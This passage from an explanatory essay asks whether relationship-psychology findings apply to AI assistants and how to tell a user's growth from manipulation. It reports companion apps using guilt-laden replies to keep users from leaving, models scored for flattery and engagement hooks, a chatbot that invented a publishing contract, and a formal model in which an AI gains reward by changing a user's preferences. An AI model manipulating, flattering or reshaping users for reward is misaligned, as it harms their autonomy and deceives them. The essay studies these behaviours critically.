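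The film also shows a threat that the experiments barely cover, which is that a partner's growth may change what one loves about them. Isaac tells Tracy that she will be a different person in six months, and that he doesn't want what he likes about her to change. He would have that worry even if she stayed in New York. Similarly, someone who loves Lena partly because she is easy to live with has reason to be uneasy about her becoming assertive, wherever she works.

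### Four kinds of change in the self-concept

Hui and colleagues measured how much support people gave, but not what happened to the people who did or didn't receive it. In 2014, Mattingly, Lewandowski and McIntyre offered a way to describe such outcomes. Their two-dimensional model of self-change classifies changes by whether a relationship added something to a person's self-concept or removed something from it, and whether that thing was good or bad. This gives four processes, which their questionnaire scores separately.

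| Process | What changes | Example | Association with relationship quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-expansion | The person gains a good quality | Lena learns to negotiate by watching Daniel deal with a builder | Positive |
| Self-contraction | The person loses a good quality | She gives up her choir and stops thinking of herself as musical | Negative |
| Self-pruning | The person loses a bad quality | She stops putting off difficult phone calls | Positive |
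| Self-adulteration | The person gains a bad quality | She picks up Daniel's habit of sneering at colleagues | Negative |

The model is useful because someone can change in several of these ways at once. Lena might become a better negotiator and stop singing in the same year. A researcher who asked only whether she had grown, or who averaged everything into one score, could miss the loss. Self-contraction is probably the easiest of the four to overlook, since a person who has stopped singing may no longer think about it.

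The associations with relationship quality are as expected, but they come from people's own accounts of how they have changed. Someone in a bad relationship may look back and see mostly losses, and a happy person may forgive a new bad habit or fail to notice it.

A bigger difficulty is that people can gain good qualities they didn't want. Suppose Daniel gradually turns Lena into the unflappable woman he admires, and she comes to see this as a good quality. She would report self-expansion, and only a record of her earlier ideals could show that she had been aiming for something else. The model can therefore supplement the comparison between actual and ideal selves but not replace it.

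### Relying on a helpful partner

A partner could also do harm by being so useful that the other person stops trying. Fitzsimons and Finkel called this self-regulatory outsourcing in their 2011 paper, *Outsourcing Self-Regulation*. In their first experiment, women thought about how their partner helped with either their health or career goals. Those who thought about help with health planned to spend less time and effort on their health in the coming week than those who thought about help with their careers. The difference was larger among women who had just done a mentally tiring task.

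In the second experiment, participants who thought about a partner's help with academic goals procrastinated more and left themselves less time for an academic task. In the third, people who cut back their effort after thinking about someone helpful reported being more committed to that person than those who didn't. If that result is sound, a relationship could feel stronger while the person puts less effort into their own goals.

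Fitzsimons and Finkel, in *Outsourcing Effort to Close Others*, suggest several reasons why a partner's help might lead people to put in less effort themselves. The help can feel like progress, and people often ease off when they think they are making progress. People also tend to work less hard when someone else is working toward the same goal. And a person who has several ways to reach a goal may become less attached to any one of them, including their own effort.

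Fitzsimons and Finkel don't think outsourcing is necessarily a mistake. Couples often divide up what they remember, so that one knows the birthdays and the other knows when the car needs a service. Fitzsimons and Finkel propose that couples may share self-control in a similar way, which they call transactive self-regulation. If Daniel keeps junk food out of the house, Lena can save her willpower for something else. Fitzsimons says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Got a Goal?* that an effect that looks harmful for one goal may help a person spread their energy across many. Whether outsourcing is a mistake depends largely on whether the partner will still be there to help.

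The basic finding has not held up well. The first experiment had only 52 participants. In *For Better or for Worse?*, Briskin, Kopetz and colleagues (2019), including Fitzsimons, repeated it with 210 women, after registering their plan in advance, and then again with 337. Both times, they found the opposite. Women who thought about their partner's help with health planned to put more time and effort into their health than women who thought about help with their careers, by .47 and .33 of a standard deviation. Women in the health groups also said they cared more about their health goals, which statistically accounted for part of the increase in planned effort.

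Tiredness didn't have a consistent effect. In the first replication, a partner's help raised planned effort only among tired participants, but in the second it raised planned effort whether or not they were tired. Briskin and colleagues also excluded many people who hadn't followed the instructions, more of them from the tiring condition. That casts more doubt on the findings about tiredness than on the main result.

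A third study, of 303 men and women, compared practical help with emotional support and found no difference in how much effort people planned to make. Women who thought about practical help were more committed to their health goals than women who thought about emotional support, but the same was not true of men. The study can't show whether either kind of support raised effort, because nobody in it thought about an unrelated goal.

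Briskin and colleagues suggest that people can interpret help in two ways. Lena may relax if she takes Daniel's help as a sign that the job is half done, or try harder if his help makes the goal seem more important or more achievable. This would reconcile the original experiments with the replications, but none of these studies directly varied how participants interpreted help.

The replications also leave part of the original claim untested, because they measured plans rather than behaviour. Briskin's (2016) thesis, also titled *Outsourcing Self-Regulation*, included a test of procrastination with 316 people, which the later article leaves out. Above all, none of these experiments followed people who had relied on a partner for years. A brief reminder that a partner is helpful may well be motivating, but the experiments don't show whether Lena could still make a difficult phone call after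 Daniel had made all of them for a decade.

Whether Daniel brings her closer to her ideal self by doing things for her may depend on what she wants. He can help her eat a healthier diet by doing the shopping, but he can't make her assertive by speaking up for her, even if doing so gets good results.

### Whose ideal, and what the influencer stands to lose

A partner's influence can go wrong because the partner promotes their own ideal rather than the person's, or because the partner stands to lose something if the person changes. Either can happen without the other. A friend with nothing at stake can still press her own idea of a good life on Lena. Daniel can understand what Lena wants and help her toward it for years, then go quiet when the job in another city comes up. Until then, his behavior would have seemed affirming.

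Having nothing to lose doesn't make someone a good influence either. Isaac was generous about London when he didn't much mind whether Tracy left, and in the studies by Hui and colleagues, less committed people generally gave less support when the threat was low. The best influence is probably someone who cares about the person and would accept the change even if they lost something by it. Hui and colleagues give the example of parents who let their children grow apart from them to become independent adults.

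The evidence for the two problems is uneven. Hui and colleagues tested the effect of having something to lose in several ways, including experiments, while the case against guiding a partner by one's own ideal rests mainly on a brief report of a correlation. What a partner stands to lose is also easier to see from outside. Lena may not know whose ideal Daniel has in mind, and he may not know himself, but both can work out what he would lose if she moved away. The same reasoning applies to a company that earns more when people keep talking to its product.

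## Is an AI assistant enough like a partner for these findings to apply?

Rusbult and colleagues expected partners to shape each other most when each depends on the other, and an AI assistant doesn't depend on its user for anything. But only part of the partner model relies on mutual dependence. To help Lena become more assertive, Daniel has to interact with her often and in many areas of her life. He also has to know who she is and who she wants to be, and act in ways that bring out assertive behaviour. An assistant could do at least some of this without depending on her.

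### Frequent contact across many areas of life

Some users clearly have enough contact with an AI. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 American and British adults who used text-based AI for social purposes. On average, they chatted for 5.5 hours a week with an AI they had set up about 19 months earlier, though a few heavy users probably pull these averages up.

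An assistant is also available when a partner is asleep or tired of the subject. In *Interpersonalized Affordances*, Eom and Renner (2026) interviewed 20 people about AI companionship. One had turned to ChatGPT after mistakes at work and on lonely evenings, when no therapist was available. Another used an AI at 2 am for worries that felt too repetitive to bring to friends. But the researchers recruited on Reddit forums about AI companions and chatbots, so the interviewees are probably unusually attached to AI.

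Most people's contact is narrower, since requests for personal guidance are a small share of conversations. Someone who works on spreadsheets with an assistant all day has frequent contact with it, but only in one area of life. The partner model therefore fits some users much better than others, even when they use the same product.

### Knowledge of the ideal and actual self

Memory allows the same picture of Lena to influence the assistant's answers for months, which makes behavioural confirmation much more plausible than if the assistant started each evening with no information about her.

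*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had stored about real people. Eighty users donated their chat histories, and 65 of them had stored memories, 2,050 in total. Users had explicitly asked ChatGPT to save only 4% of them. About half contained psychological information. Of those, 73% recorded desires, including preferences and goals, and only 11% recorded beliefs, including self-concept and values.

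So ChatGPT had stored much more about what people wanted than about what they thought they were like. For Lena, it might have a note that she wants to be assertive, but nothing about her losing her thread when someone interrupts her. The sculptor in Rusbult and colleagues' account needs both kinds of information. The figure for desires also overstates how much ChatGPT had stored about people's ideals, because a taste in music would count as a desire.

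A model acting as judge rated 77% of the memories as stated in or paraphrased from the user's own messages, and only 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. But the assistant usually has only Lena's account of herself at parties, while Daniel has seen her there and can disagree with it.

Users may also struggle to correct mistakes. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested memory in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. On average, detailed questioning revealed 21.2% more stored information than the products' visible memory showed.

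### Drawing out new behaviour

An assistant can do much of what an affirming partner does in conversation. It can help Lena plan a refusal, let her rehearse it and ask why she gave in last time. But it can't bring up the landlord story at dinner or leave her room to answer a question at a party. She has to carry what she practised in the chat into Monday's meeting on her own, and the couple studies don't show how often people manage that.

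In those studies, people also reported moving further toward their ideals when their partner challenged them. Some users like AI because it requires little of them. One of Eom and Renner's participants described it as socialising "without all the baggage". The lack of demands may make it easier for Lena to admit what she wants, but it could also remove some of the pressure that helps her change.

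Users also have unusual control over the assistant's side of the relationship. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,374 online discussions about Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. Users played a role themselves while also shaping the character's identity. *Digital Companionship* (2025) describes a user who regretted how a relationship with a chatbot had gone and could reset it. Lena could ask her assistant to challenge her every time she apologises, and get more consistent help than Daniel would give, but she could also tell it to stop as soon as the challenge became uncomfortable.

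### Closeness without believing in a mind

Self-expansion theory, developed by Arthur Aron and other psychologists, is another reason to think an assistant could affect someone's self-concept. According to the theory, people want to increase their abilities, perspectives and resources, and they do so partly by including others in their sense of self. Researchers have applied the theory to nature, God and brands as well as to other people.

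Sahandi and Banks used it to interpret their survey. Their results bear on general assistants because 75% of participants named a general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, as their companion. The researchers used a statistical method called latent profile analysis to group participants who gave similar patterns of answers about how enriching the exchanges felt, how connected they felt to the AI, how much its usefulness motivated them, how far they thought it could have feelings, and how much it overlapped with their sense of self. Participants rated overlap by choosing from seven pairs of circles, ranging from separate to almost merged.

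The table shows average scores from 1 to 7. Relatedness means feeling close to others and cared for. The researchers did not use relatedness or loneliness to form the groups.

| Group | Share of users | Usefulness | Overlap with self | AI can feel | Relatedness | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 4.56 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 2.67 | 4.05 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 5.40 | 2.28 | 1.69 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
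| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 5.21 | 3.38 | 3.43 | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 6.23 | 4.58 | 3.36 | 5.10 | 3.39 |
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 6.95 | 5.69 | 3.94 | 6.00 | 2.63 |

The users who felt closest to their AI were also the ones most motivated by its usefulness. This counts against a neat division between those who use AI as a tool and those who use it as a companion. Lena might become attached to an assistant partly because it drafts her emails well.

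Users could bond with the AI without being convinced that it had a mind. Even the intimate-bonded group scored just below the midpoint on whether it could feel. However, closer groups generally believed more strongly that it could, and an average near the midpoint could come from a mix of firm believers and firm sceptics. The survey also asked only about the capacity to feel, not to plan or act. The result still matters for the partner model because it suggests that Lena's assistant could become important to her even if she regards it as software.

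Group membership accounted for 34% of the variation in relatedness, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. The first figure is less impressive than it looks because the relatedness questions asked how interacting with the AI affected people's feelings of closeness, and the researchers had already used connection with the AI to form the groups. The researchers surveyed people only once, so they can't tell whether AI made the closest users less lonely or whether less lonely people bond more easily with an AI. The intimate-bonded group contained only about 30 people. Some statistical criteria favoured six groups, but the researchers chose five because the sixth split existing ones.

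The bigger limitation for this subject is that nobody recorded the users' ideals or tracked changes in their traits. Sahandi and Banks interpret the groups as different degrees of self-expansion, but feeling that an AI is part of oneself is different from becoming more capable. Lena could choose the pair of circles that overlaps most while moving away from the person she wants to be.

Some users may not experience the AI as a partner. The people in *Rewriting the Self* saw it as a mirror, another self or a social actor, depending on how much its wording sounded like them. If Lena mistakes the AI's suggestion for her own thought, she may not question it as she would Daniel's advice.

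### Influence from something with no life of its own

Daniel's hopes for Lena affect only Lena, whereas one model talks to millions of people. If training has made the model lean toward tact, that tendency can influence all of them, whatever their own ideals. The result would resemble Pygmalion influence, even if the model has no ideal of its own and nobody intended the effect. Memory and users' instructions make the model's answers vary, but they probably don't remove every shared tendency.

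An assistant also has little life of its own to share. Lena can learn to negotiate by watching Daniel deal with a builder, and she can meet people through him who treat her differently. An assistant can describe a negotiation, but it would be making up any story about hiring a builder itself.

Sharma, Vohra and Vowels reviewed 130 studies of conversational AI in therapy, companionship and education. They concluded that it can help people steady their emotions, reflect and rehearse skills. But they found it structurally limited in offering mutual vulnerability, repairing a relationship after conflict and affirming someone's ideal self in a well-judged way. The first limit seems hard to overcome, since an assistant has nothing comparable to confide or risk. The last may not be permanent, because affirmation depends largely on what an assistant knows about the user and how it responds, and developers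 can improve both.

An assistant gains nothing when Lena grows, but it may be easier to confide in than Daniel because it loses nothing if she takes a job in another city. The company behind it could still lose a customer if she no longer needed its product.

### What happens when the user wants to leave

Hui and colleagues found that commitment no longer increased people's support for their partner when the partner's aims seriously threatened the relationship. For a chatbot, the simplest comparable situation is a user who wants to stop talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six companion apps responded when users wanted to stop. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so longer use can be profitable.

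The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations with each app. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said goodbye, and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative. Manipulative replies included "You're leaving already?" and pleas not to abandon the chatbot. They made up 59% of the replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai, 13.5% from Chai and none from Flourish, a wellness app. The average across all six apps was 31%, or 37% without Flourish.

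These rates fit a commercial explanation only loosely. Flourish is a public benefit corporation and was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras. But Chai, which carried advertising, had a much lower rate than Replika, which carried none. On three of the apps, the researchers chatted with popular characters, some of which may have been written to be clingy. The study doesn't establish whether the replies came from developers' instructions, training or something else.

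The tactics kept people talking. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, participants chatted with a GPT-4-based companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell, they stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When it replied that it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. The other four tactics kept them for 42 to 63 seconds. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five tactics. Enjoyment explained neither effect. In a follow-up experiment, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation, so it didn't depend on a long relationship.

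The "one more thing" reply also provoked little backlash. When 1,137 people read the different replies, the needy and coercive ones made them more inclined to stop using the app, but this one did not. A company that relied on complaints or cancellations to spot manipulation could therefore miss the tactic that worked best.

This is an incomplete test of whether support weakens when the user's aim is to leave. De Freitas and colleagues didn't measure how supportive the apps were of other aims, so we can't compare that support with how the apps responded to goodbyes. Logging off for the night is also a much smaller step than deciding to rely on an app less. A closer test would have users tell the app that they want to spend their evenings with friends instead, and compare its replies with those it gives to a goal that keeps them chatting.

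De Freitas and colleagues deliberately excluded general-purpose assistants. Their experiments used scripted goodbyes, so they show how people react to such messages, not how often ChatGPT or Claude would send them. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an early test of manipulative design in general models, included user retention. More recently, *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations. It checked the replies against a code covering flattery, invented personal lives and "engagement hooks", meaning attempts to prolong a conversation or encourage return visits beyond what the user asked for.

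Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, used engagement hooks in about 36% of the relevant checks. Across the whole code, the four newest models' violation rates ranged from 13.8% of checks for Grok 4.7 to about 34% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers chose messages that had already drawn violations from older models, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Engagement hooks are also hard to judge consistently. The verdict on hooks changed in 14 of 36 comparisons when the researchers slightly reworded messages. Still, general assistants evidently can show some of this behaviour, though the study didn't test what they do when a user says goodbye.

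Companies that make AI assistants may have different incentives from those that make companion apps. If Lena pays a flat monthly fee, a longer chat raises the company's computing bill and brings in no extra money, so the company gains mainly from her staying subscribed. If it sold advertising, it would have more reason to prolong her visits. An assistant trained on people's preferences might also learn to hold their attention without anyone planning it.

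### Which predictions carry over

The predictions that carry over most safely depend mostly on the person being influenced. Lena should benefit more from support for her own ideal than from general praise, whoever provides it, and advice should work better when it accounts for her actual weaknesses. Expectations that an assistant repeats over months could also affect how she behaves, particularly if she discusses much of her life with it and it has a memory. These are still predictions, since even among couples most of the evidence is correlational.

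The effect sizes from the couple studies don't carry over to AI assistants. Those studies measured people who shared homes, friends and routines, so their figures are a poor guide to the effects on someone who asks an assistant for advice twice a month. Researchers would also need new evidence on whether behaviour rehearsed in a chat lasts outside it, and whether encouragement means as much to people when it requires no effort or sacrifice from the giver.

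The prediction about threats to the relationship needs the most revision. Among couples, it concerned how committed a partner felt. For assistants, researchers should instead compare how products that earn money in different ways respond when users say they want to rely on them less.

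## When is a change in someone's aims growth, and when is it manipulation?

The Michelangelo model uses a person's ideal self as the standard for judging influence on them, which works well while that ideal stays the same. But an assistant may change the ideal itself. If it led Lena to value tact over assertiveness and then helped her become more tactful, she would truthfully report that it supports her ideal and that she has moved closer to it. Her report would be the same whether she had outgrown the old ideal or the assistant had worn it down.

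We can try to tell growth from manipulation by asking what Lena wanted beforehand, whether she approves of the change afterwards, whether she could inspect the reasons for it, and how the new desire arose. Each test has a serious problem.

### What the person wanted beforehand

Using Lena's earlier ideals is appealing because the assistant can't have shaped an ideal she held before she first used it. If a record from that time put assertiveness first and didn't mention tact, the later shift would count against the assistant.

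People often have good reason to leave an ideal behind, and sometimes they couldn't have judged the new one in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued this in 2014 in her work on transformative experience. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) summarises her view that some experiences give people knowledge they could not have had beforehand, and that some also change their preferences, values and identity. Having a child is the usual example. A woman without children can read about sleepless nights, but she can't know what it will be like to love this child, and the child will probably change what she cares about. If she used to value promotion highly and now cares less about it, judging the change only by her earlier ideals would mean saying that she is worse off.

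Paul's examples are mostly big choices. The philosopher Agnes Callard is more interested in the slow work of changing what one values, which she calls aspiration. Katsafanas (2019) explains in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration* that the aspirant is trying to acquire a value she only partly understands, and that she comes to understand it better as she acquires it. For example, someone who takes a course because she would like to love opera can't yet hear what opera lovers hear. Callard argues in *Proleptic Reasons* that learning to value something new differs from satisfying the values one already has.

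*The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) sets out a dilemma about changing one's own values. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she hasn't really changed, but if they don't, it is hard to see how she made the change herself. Callard's answer is that someone who aspires to new values takes direction from the person she is trying to become, even though she has only a vague idea of that person so far.

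Lena's ideal could develop this way. In January she might picture an assertive person as someone who wins arguments. By June she may have learned that assertiveness mostly means saying no early and calmly. She would fall short of her first picture, but she would now understand what she was after.

When someone's aims depart from their earlier ideals, that is still a warning sign and needs explaining, even if the explanation turns out to be a good one. People can also have views in advance about how they would be willing to change. In January, Lena might have said she would happily drop her ideal after trying it out at work, but not because a piece of software kept suggesting patience.

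### What the person approves of afterwards

An alternative is to ask Lena now whether she is glad to prefer tact. If she is, the preference is her own according to an influential family of theories associated with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In these theories, a desire is a person's own if she reflects on it and identifies with it.

A person's approval of a changed desire may not show that the change was growth, because whatever changed the desire may also have changed her judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025) describes the objection that manipulation or oppression can taint a person's reflections as much as her everyday decisions. Checking those reflections by reflecting on them again leads to an infinite regress. People also have plenty of traits that are authentically theirs but that they don't much like,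 so disapproval doesn't show that a trait isn't their own.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries turns out to satisfy her more than nagging her about vegetables. She ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

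Defenders of endorsement usually reply by adding conditions, for instance that the reflection must be free of distorting influences or have the right kind of history. Lena's approval would mean more if she gave it some weeks after she last used the assistant, having reread the conversations in which her aim changed. But whether her approval counts then depends largely on these conditions, which concern how she came to approve.

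### Why training can favour changing the user

The choice between earlier and later selves is also an engineering problem, because a developer who trains an AI to satisfy people has to decide whose satisfaction counts. Carroll and colleagues worked out the consequences mathematically. In their model, the AI takes an action at each step, which can change both the situation and the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how they evaluate what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state, written θ, comes with its own reward function R, a rule that scores what the AI does. The AI tries to maximise a total:

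total reward = sum over all steps of R<sub>θ</sub>(situation, action, next situation)

Standard methods assume that a person's reward function is fixed. If the person's preferences can change, two versions of the same person may score the same action differently, and the formula has no definite result until someone chooses which version's scores to use.

The researchers illustrate this with Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob scores this content at −100 now, but would score more of it at +100 once converted. If the AI does nothing, he returns to his original state. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, and doing nothing scores zero, two steps of conspiracy content total −100 + 100 = 0 and three steps total 100. An AI planning more than two steps ahead therefore gets a higher total by converting him. If only the final Bob's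 opinion counts, one step is enough, because the conspiracy theorist scores every step, including the one that converted him.

Both ways of scoring resemble existing practice. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time collect each click from the person as they are at that moment. Training a chatbot on human preferences is closer to using the final score, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. The second resemblance is loose, because a person comparing two answers hasn't been influenced by either for a year.

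Carroll and colleagues also proved a more general result for a simple case with two possible versions of a person and a one-way change between them. If an AI could get higher average scores in the long run by changing the person than by not doing so, it will make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. Planning over shorter periods removes some of these incentives but creates others. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks now but erodes trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

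Scoring everything by the person's original preferences can keep him stuck in them, even though it sounds safer. A therapy chatbot trained on what a user wanted at the start might go on encouraging the unhealthy thinking he endorsed then. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI would pull him back whenever he began to have doubts. Scoring this way can also push people away from their original preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will lead him into a life he then dislikes and keep him there.

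The researchers compared eight objectives and found a weakness in each.

| Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Can reward making the person easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Ignores the objections of every earlier self |
| The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping them do better than that, and can still reward unwanted influence |
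| The person at each moment, with the AI barred from affecting how their preferences develop | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
| The person now, with no regard for the future | Still permits clickbait and similar tactics |
| One version chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it |
| Every version the person could become, all of whom must do at least as well as if the AI did nothing | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

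The last objective permits influence when every possible version of the person would welcome it, or at least not mind. In Bob's case the two versions disagree completely, so the AI may do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers face a trade-off between building systems that are often too cautious to help and making contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable, at the risk of getting them wrong.

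These are toy examples in which the AI's designers know everyone's preferences exactly. They prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often a product like ChatGPT changes anyone's aims. More importantly for Lena, the researchers also observe that retelling Bob's story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. For instance, he might have started out hating jazz and learned to love it. The numbers record who prefers what, but not whether the AI taught him something or tricked him. The researchers acknowledge that their model can't directly represent a person's preferences about how they change.

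### Whether the person can inspect the reasons

One way to distinguish growth from manipulation is to ask whether the influence was open. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand their own decision. Rational persuasion, by contrast, offers reasons the person can evaluate. Coercion removes their acceptable options, but they generally know it is happening.

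By this definition, only some nudges are manipulative. A nutrition label gives people information to think about. A cafeteria that puts the salad at eye level relies on people not noticing, so Susser and colleagues consider the placement plausibly manipulative, though it may still be justified.

They also hold that manipulation does some harm even when it moves people toward goals they chose themselves. They imagine someone who has fought a bad habit for years and one day finds it gone. He would be pleased, but he might also be confused and suspicious about why. This view departs from the Michelangelo model, in which a partner can affirm someone's ideal without either of them noticing. Daniel isn't manipulating anyone if he is simply being himself at dinner, but a company would be manipulating Lena if it secretly adjusted its assistant's tone to exploit her need for approval, even if she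 became more assertive as a result.

The main objection is that a lot of manipulation happens openly. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows the case of Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is dangerous and tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear, knowing how guilty this will make her feel. She cancels. Her father did all of this openly, as did the companion apps that pleaded with users not to leave.

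Susser and colleagues reply that once people know someone is working on them, they can take it into account, so an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one. That doesn't fit Janice well, since she can see what her father is doing and gives in anyway. Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence, which *Rethinking Manipulation* renames indifference because a manipulator may plan with great care. On this view, influence is manipulative when the influencer didn't choose the method in order to show the other person good reasons, which fits Janice's father, who chose guilt because it works.

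Klenk's account suits AI better than Susser and colleagues' in one respect. Theirs requires an intention, and it is unclear whose intention lies behind a habit that an assistant picked up in training. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes looking at non-accidental influence, whether or not anyone intended it, which would include influence by generative AI. If an assistant calls Lena insightful because such phrases scored well with a preference model, the phrase isn't there to inform her. The account may cover too much, since training on preferences affects nearly everything an assistant writes, including its good advice. It seems more useful to apply it to particular habits, by checking whether the assistant would have praised Lena's decision just as warmly if she had made the opposite one.

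Whether hidden influence makes people less autonomous is partly a factual question. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that the effect needs empirical testing and doesn't follow by definition.

### What EU law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act sets a higher bar than either philosophical account. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they meet two conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead someone to a decision that they would not otherwise have taken and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others. Article 5 separately bans systems that distort behaviour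 in harmful ways by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a company can't escape it merely by showing that it meant no harm. But the harm must be significant, which excludes many cases. If Lena slowly came to prefer tact because her assistant tended to favor it, she would struggle to name one decision it had distorted, or to show serious damage. The Act's preamble also states that common, lawful commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. An assistant could therefore comply with the ban and still do something Susser and colleagues would call manipulative.

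### How the desire arose

The philosopher John Christman turned attention from the desire itself to its history. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman proposed in 1991. Applied to Lena's new preference for tact, they are:

- she did not resist the way the preference developed when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
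- her lack of resistance did not come from something that inhibits self-reflection;
- her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Christman later told Mele that the person should also be minimally rational in the present. The conditions allow great changes, including ones her earlier self would not have predicted. They also allow influence she never noticed, as long as she would have accepted it if she had.

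That "if" is hard to settle when influence is slow, because the answer may depend on when Lena does the imagining. In January she might have objected to an assistant that kept recommending patience, but by December she may find the same advice wise. The Stanford entry notes doubts about whether historical theories avoid the problems of endorsement, because a person's history also produces the standards by which she reviews it. And if Schiller and colleagues are right that relationships shape people's preferences from the start, no earlier version of Lena was free of influence either.

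But Christman's conditions don't need one. They require only that nothing blocked her reflection at the time, and some blocks are fairly easy to recognise, such as exhaustion, flattery or an undisclosed commercial motive. An assistant's influence can also be easier to check than a partner's, because the conversations can leave a transcript. Daniel can't reconstruct ten years of dinners, but Lena could discover that her assistant suggested patience on forty evenings and looking for another job on two. She may still decide that patience was good advice, but if she feels tricked, that is evidence against the change.

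### Futures that look chosen too early

Even an honest assistant may make a new aim look more settled than it is. Ji's May 2026 paper raises this concern, building on an essay about big decisions by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. In Ji's account, a person who opts recognises that she is making a decision that will change her and that she can't easily reverse, and she knows what she is giving up. Someone who converts takes on a new outlook under pressure that overrides her own agency. Someone who drifts takes small steps without realising that they add up to a commitment. The three differ in how people enter a future, and a life someone drifted into may still be happy.

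Ji argues that AI can make conversion and drift look like opting. The paper opens with a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. A chatbot praised the poems for months, then claimed to be negotiating a 100,000-yuan publishing contract and told him where to meet an agent. When no agent came, he printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

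That chatbot invented facts, but Ji thinks the problem can arise without any falsehood. Suppose Lena mentions one evening that she sometimes thinks about setting up her own accountancy practice. By bedtime she could have a name for it, a budget and a draft letter of resignation. Even if all of it is accurate, the plan is now far more developed than her wish to carry it out. She hasn't yet found out whether she likes looking for clients, and she could easily mistake the detail of the plan for the strength of her wish.

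Ji proposes that AI systems should admit what they can't predict about such choices, state which values a recommendation assumes, and keep alternatives visible until people commit. The argument is conceptual, and Ji doesn't measure how common the problem is or say how an observer could tell a real choice from an illusory one. A friend's enthusiasm can also go beyond what a person wants. The difference may be mostly speed, since an AI can produce a business plan in ten minutes and few friends can.

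Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, consider an earlier stage, when people are working out which futures are possible for them. An affordance is something an environment makes possible for a particular person, as stairs allow climbing for someone who can walk but not for someone in a wheelchair. Aspirational affordances are the ways shared concepts, images and stories expand or limit what people can imagine becoming. The same story can help one reader imagine a new career and mean nothing to another, so an AI's output alone doesn't determine its effect.

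Novels and advertisements have always had this kind of influence. Fazelpour and Magnani think AI deserves special scrutiny because its suggestions are personal and arrive in private, where nobody else can dispute them. AI also helps produce the films, adverts and books that people might otherwise have compared it with, and a few companies control the main systems. In an informal test, they asked the image generator DALL-E to show Iranian girls outside their school in 2040. The pictures had drones and holographic tablets but left social and political conditions largely unchanged, even though schoolgirls had been central to recent protests against compulsory hijab. The images illustrate how a picture of the future can leave out the change people most want, though a handful from one system can't establish a general pattern.

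The other tests can miss options that an assistant leaves out. Lena can inspect every reason her assistant gives her and still never consider an option it didn't mention. She would have no reason to resist, and nothing in her transcript would look wrong. To find such omissions, someone would have to compare the assistant's suggestions across many users, or ask people who know Lena what they would have suggested.

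### Four versions of Lena's year

The table applies the four tests to different ways Lena's year with an assistant might go.

| What the assistant does | Fits her earlier ideal? | Does she approve afterwards? | Could she inspect the reasons? | Would she accept how the change arose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports her aim of being assertive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flatters her about how assertive she is | Apparently | Yes | No | Probably not |
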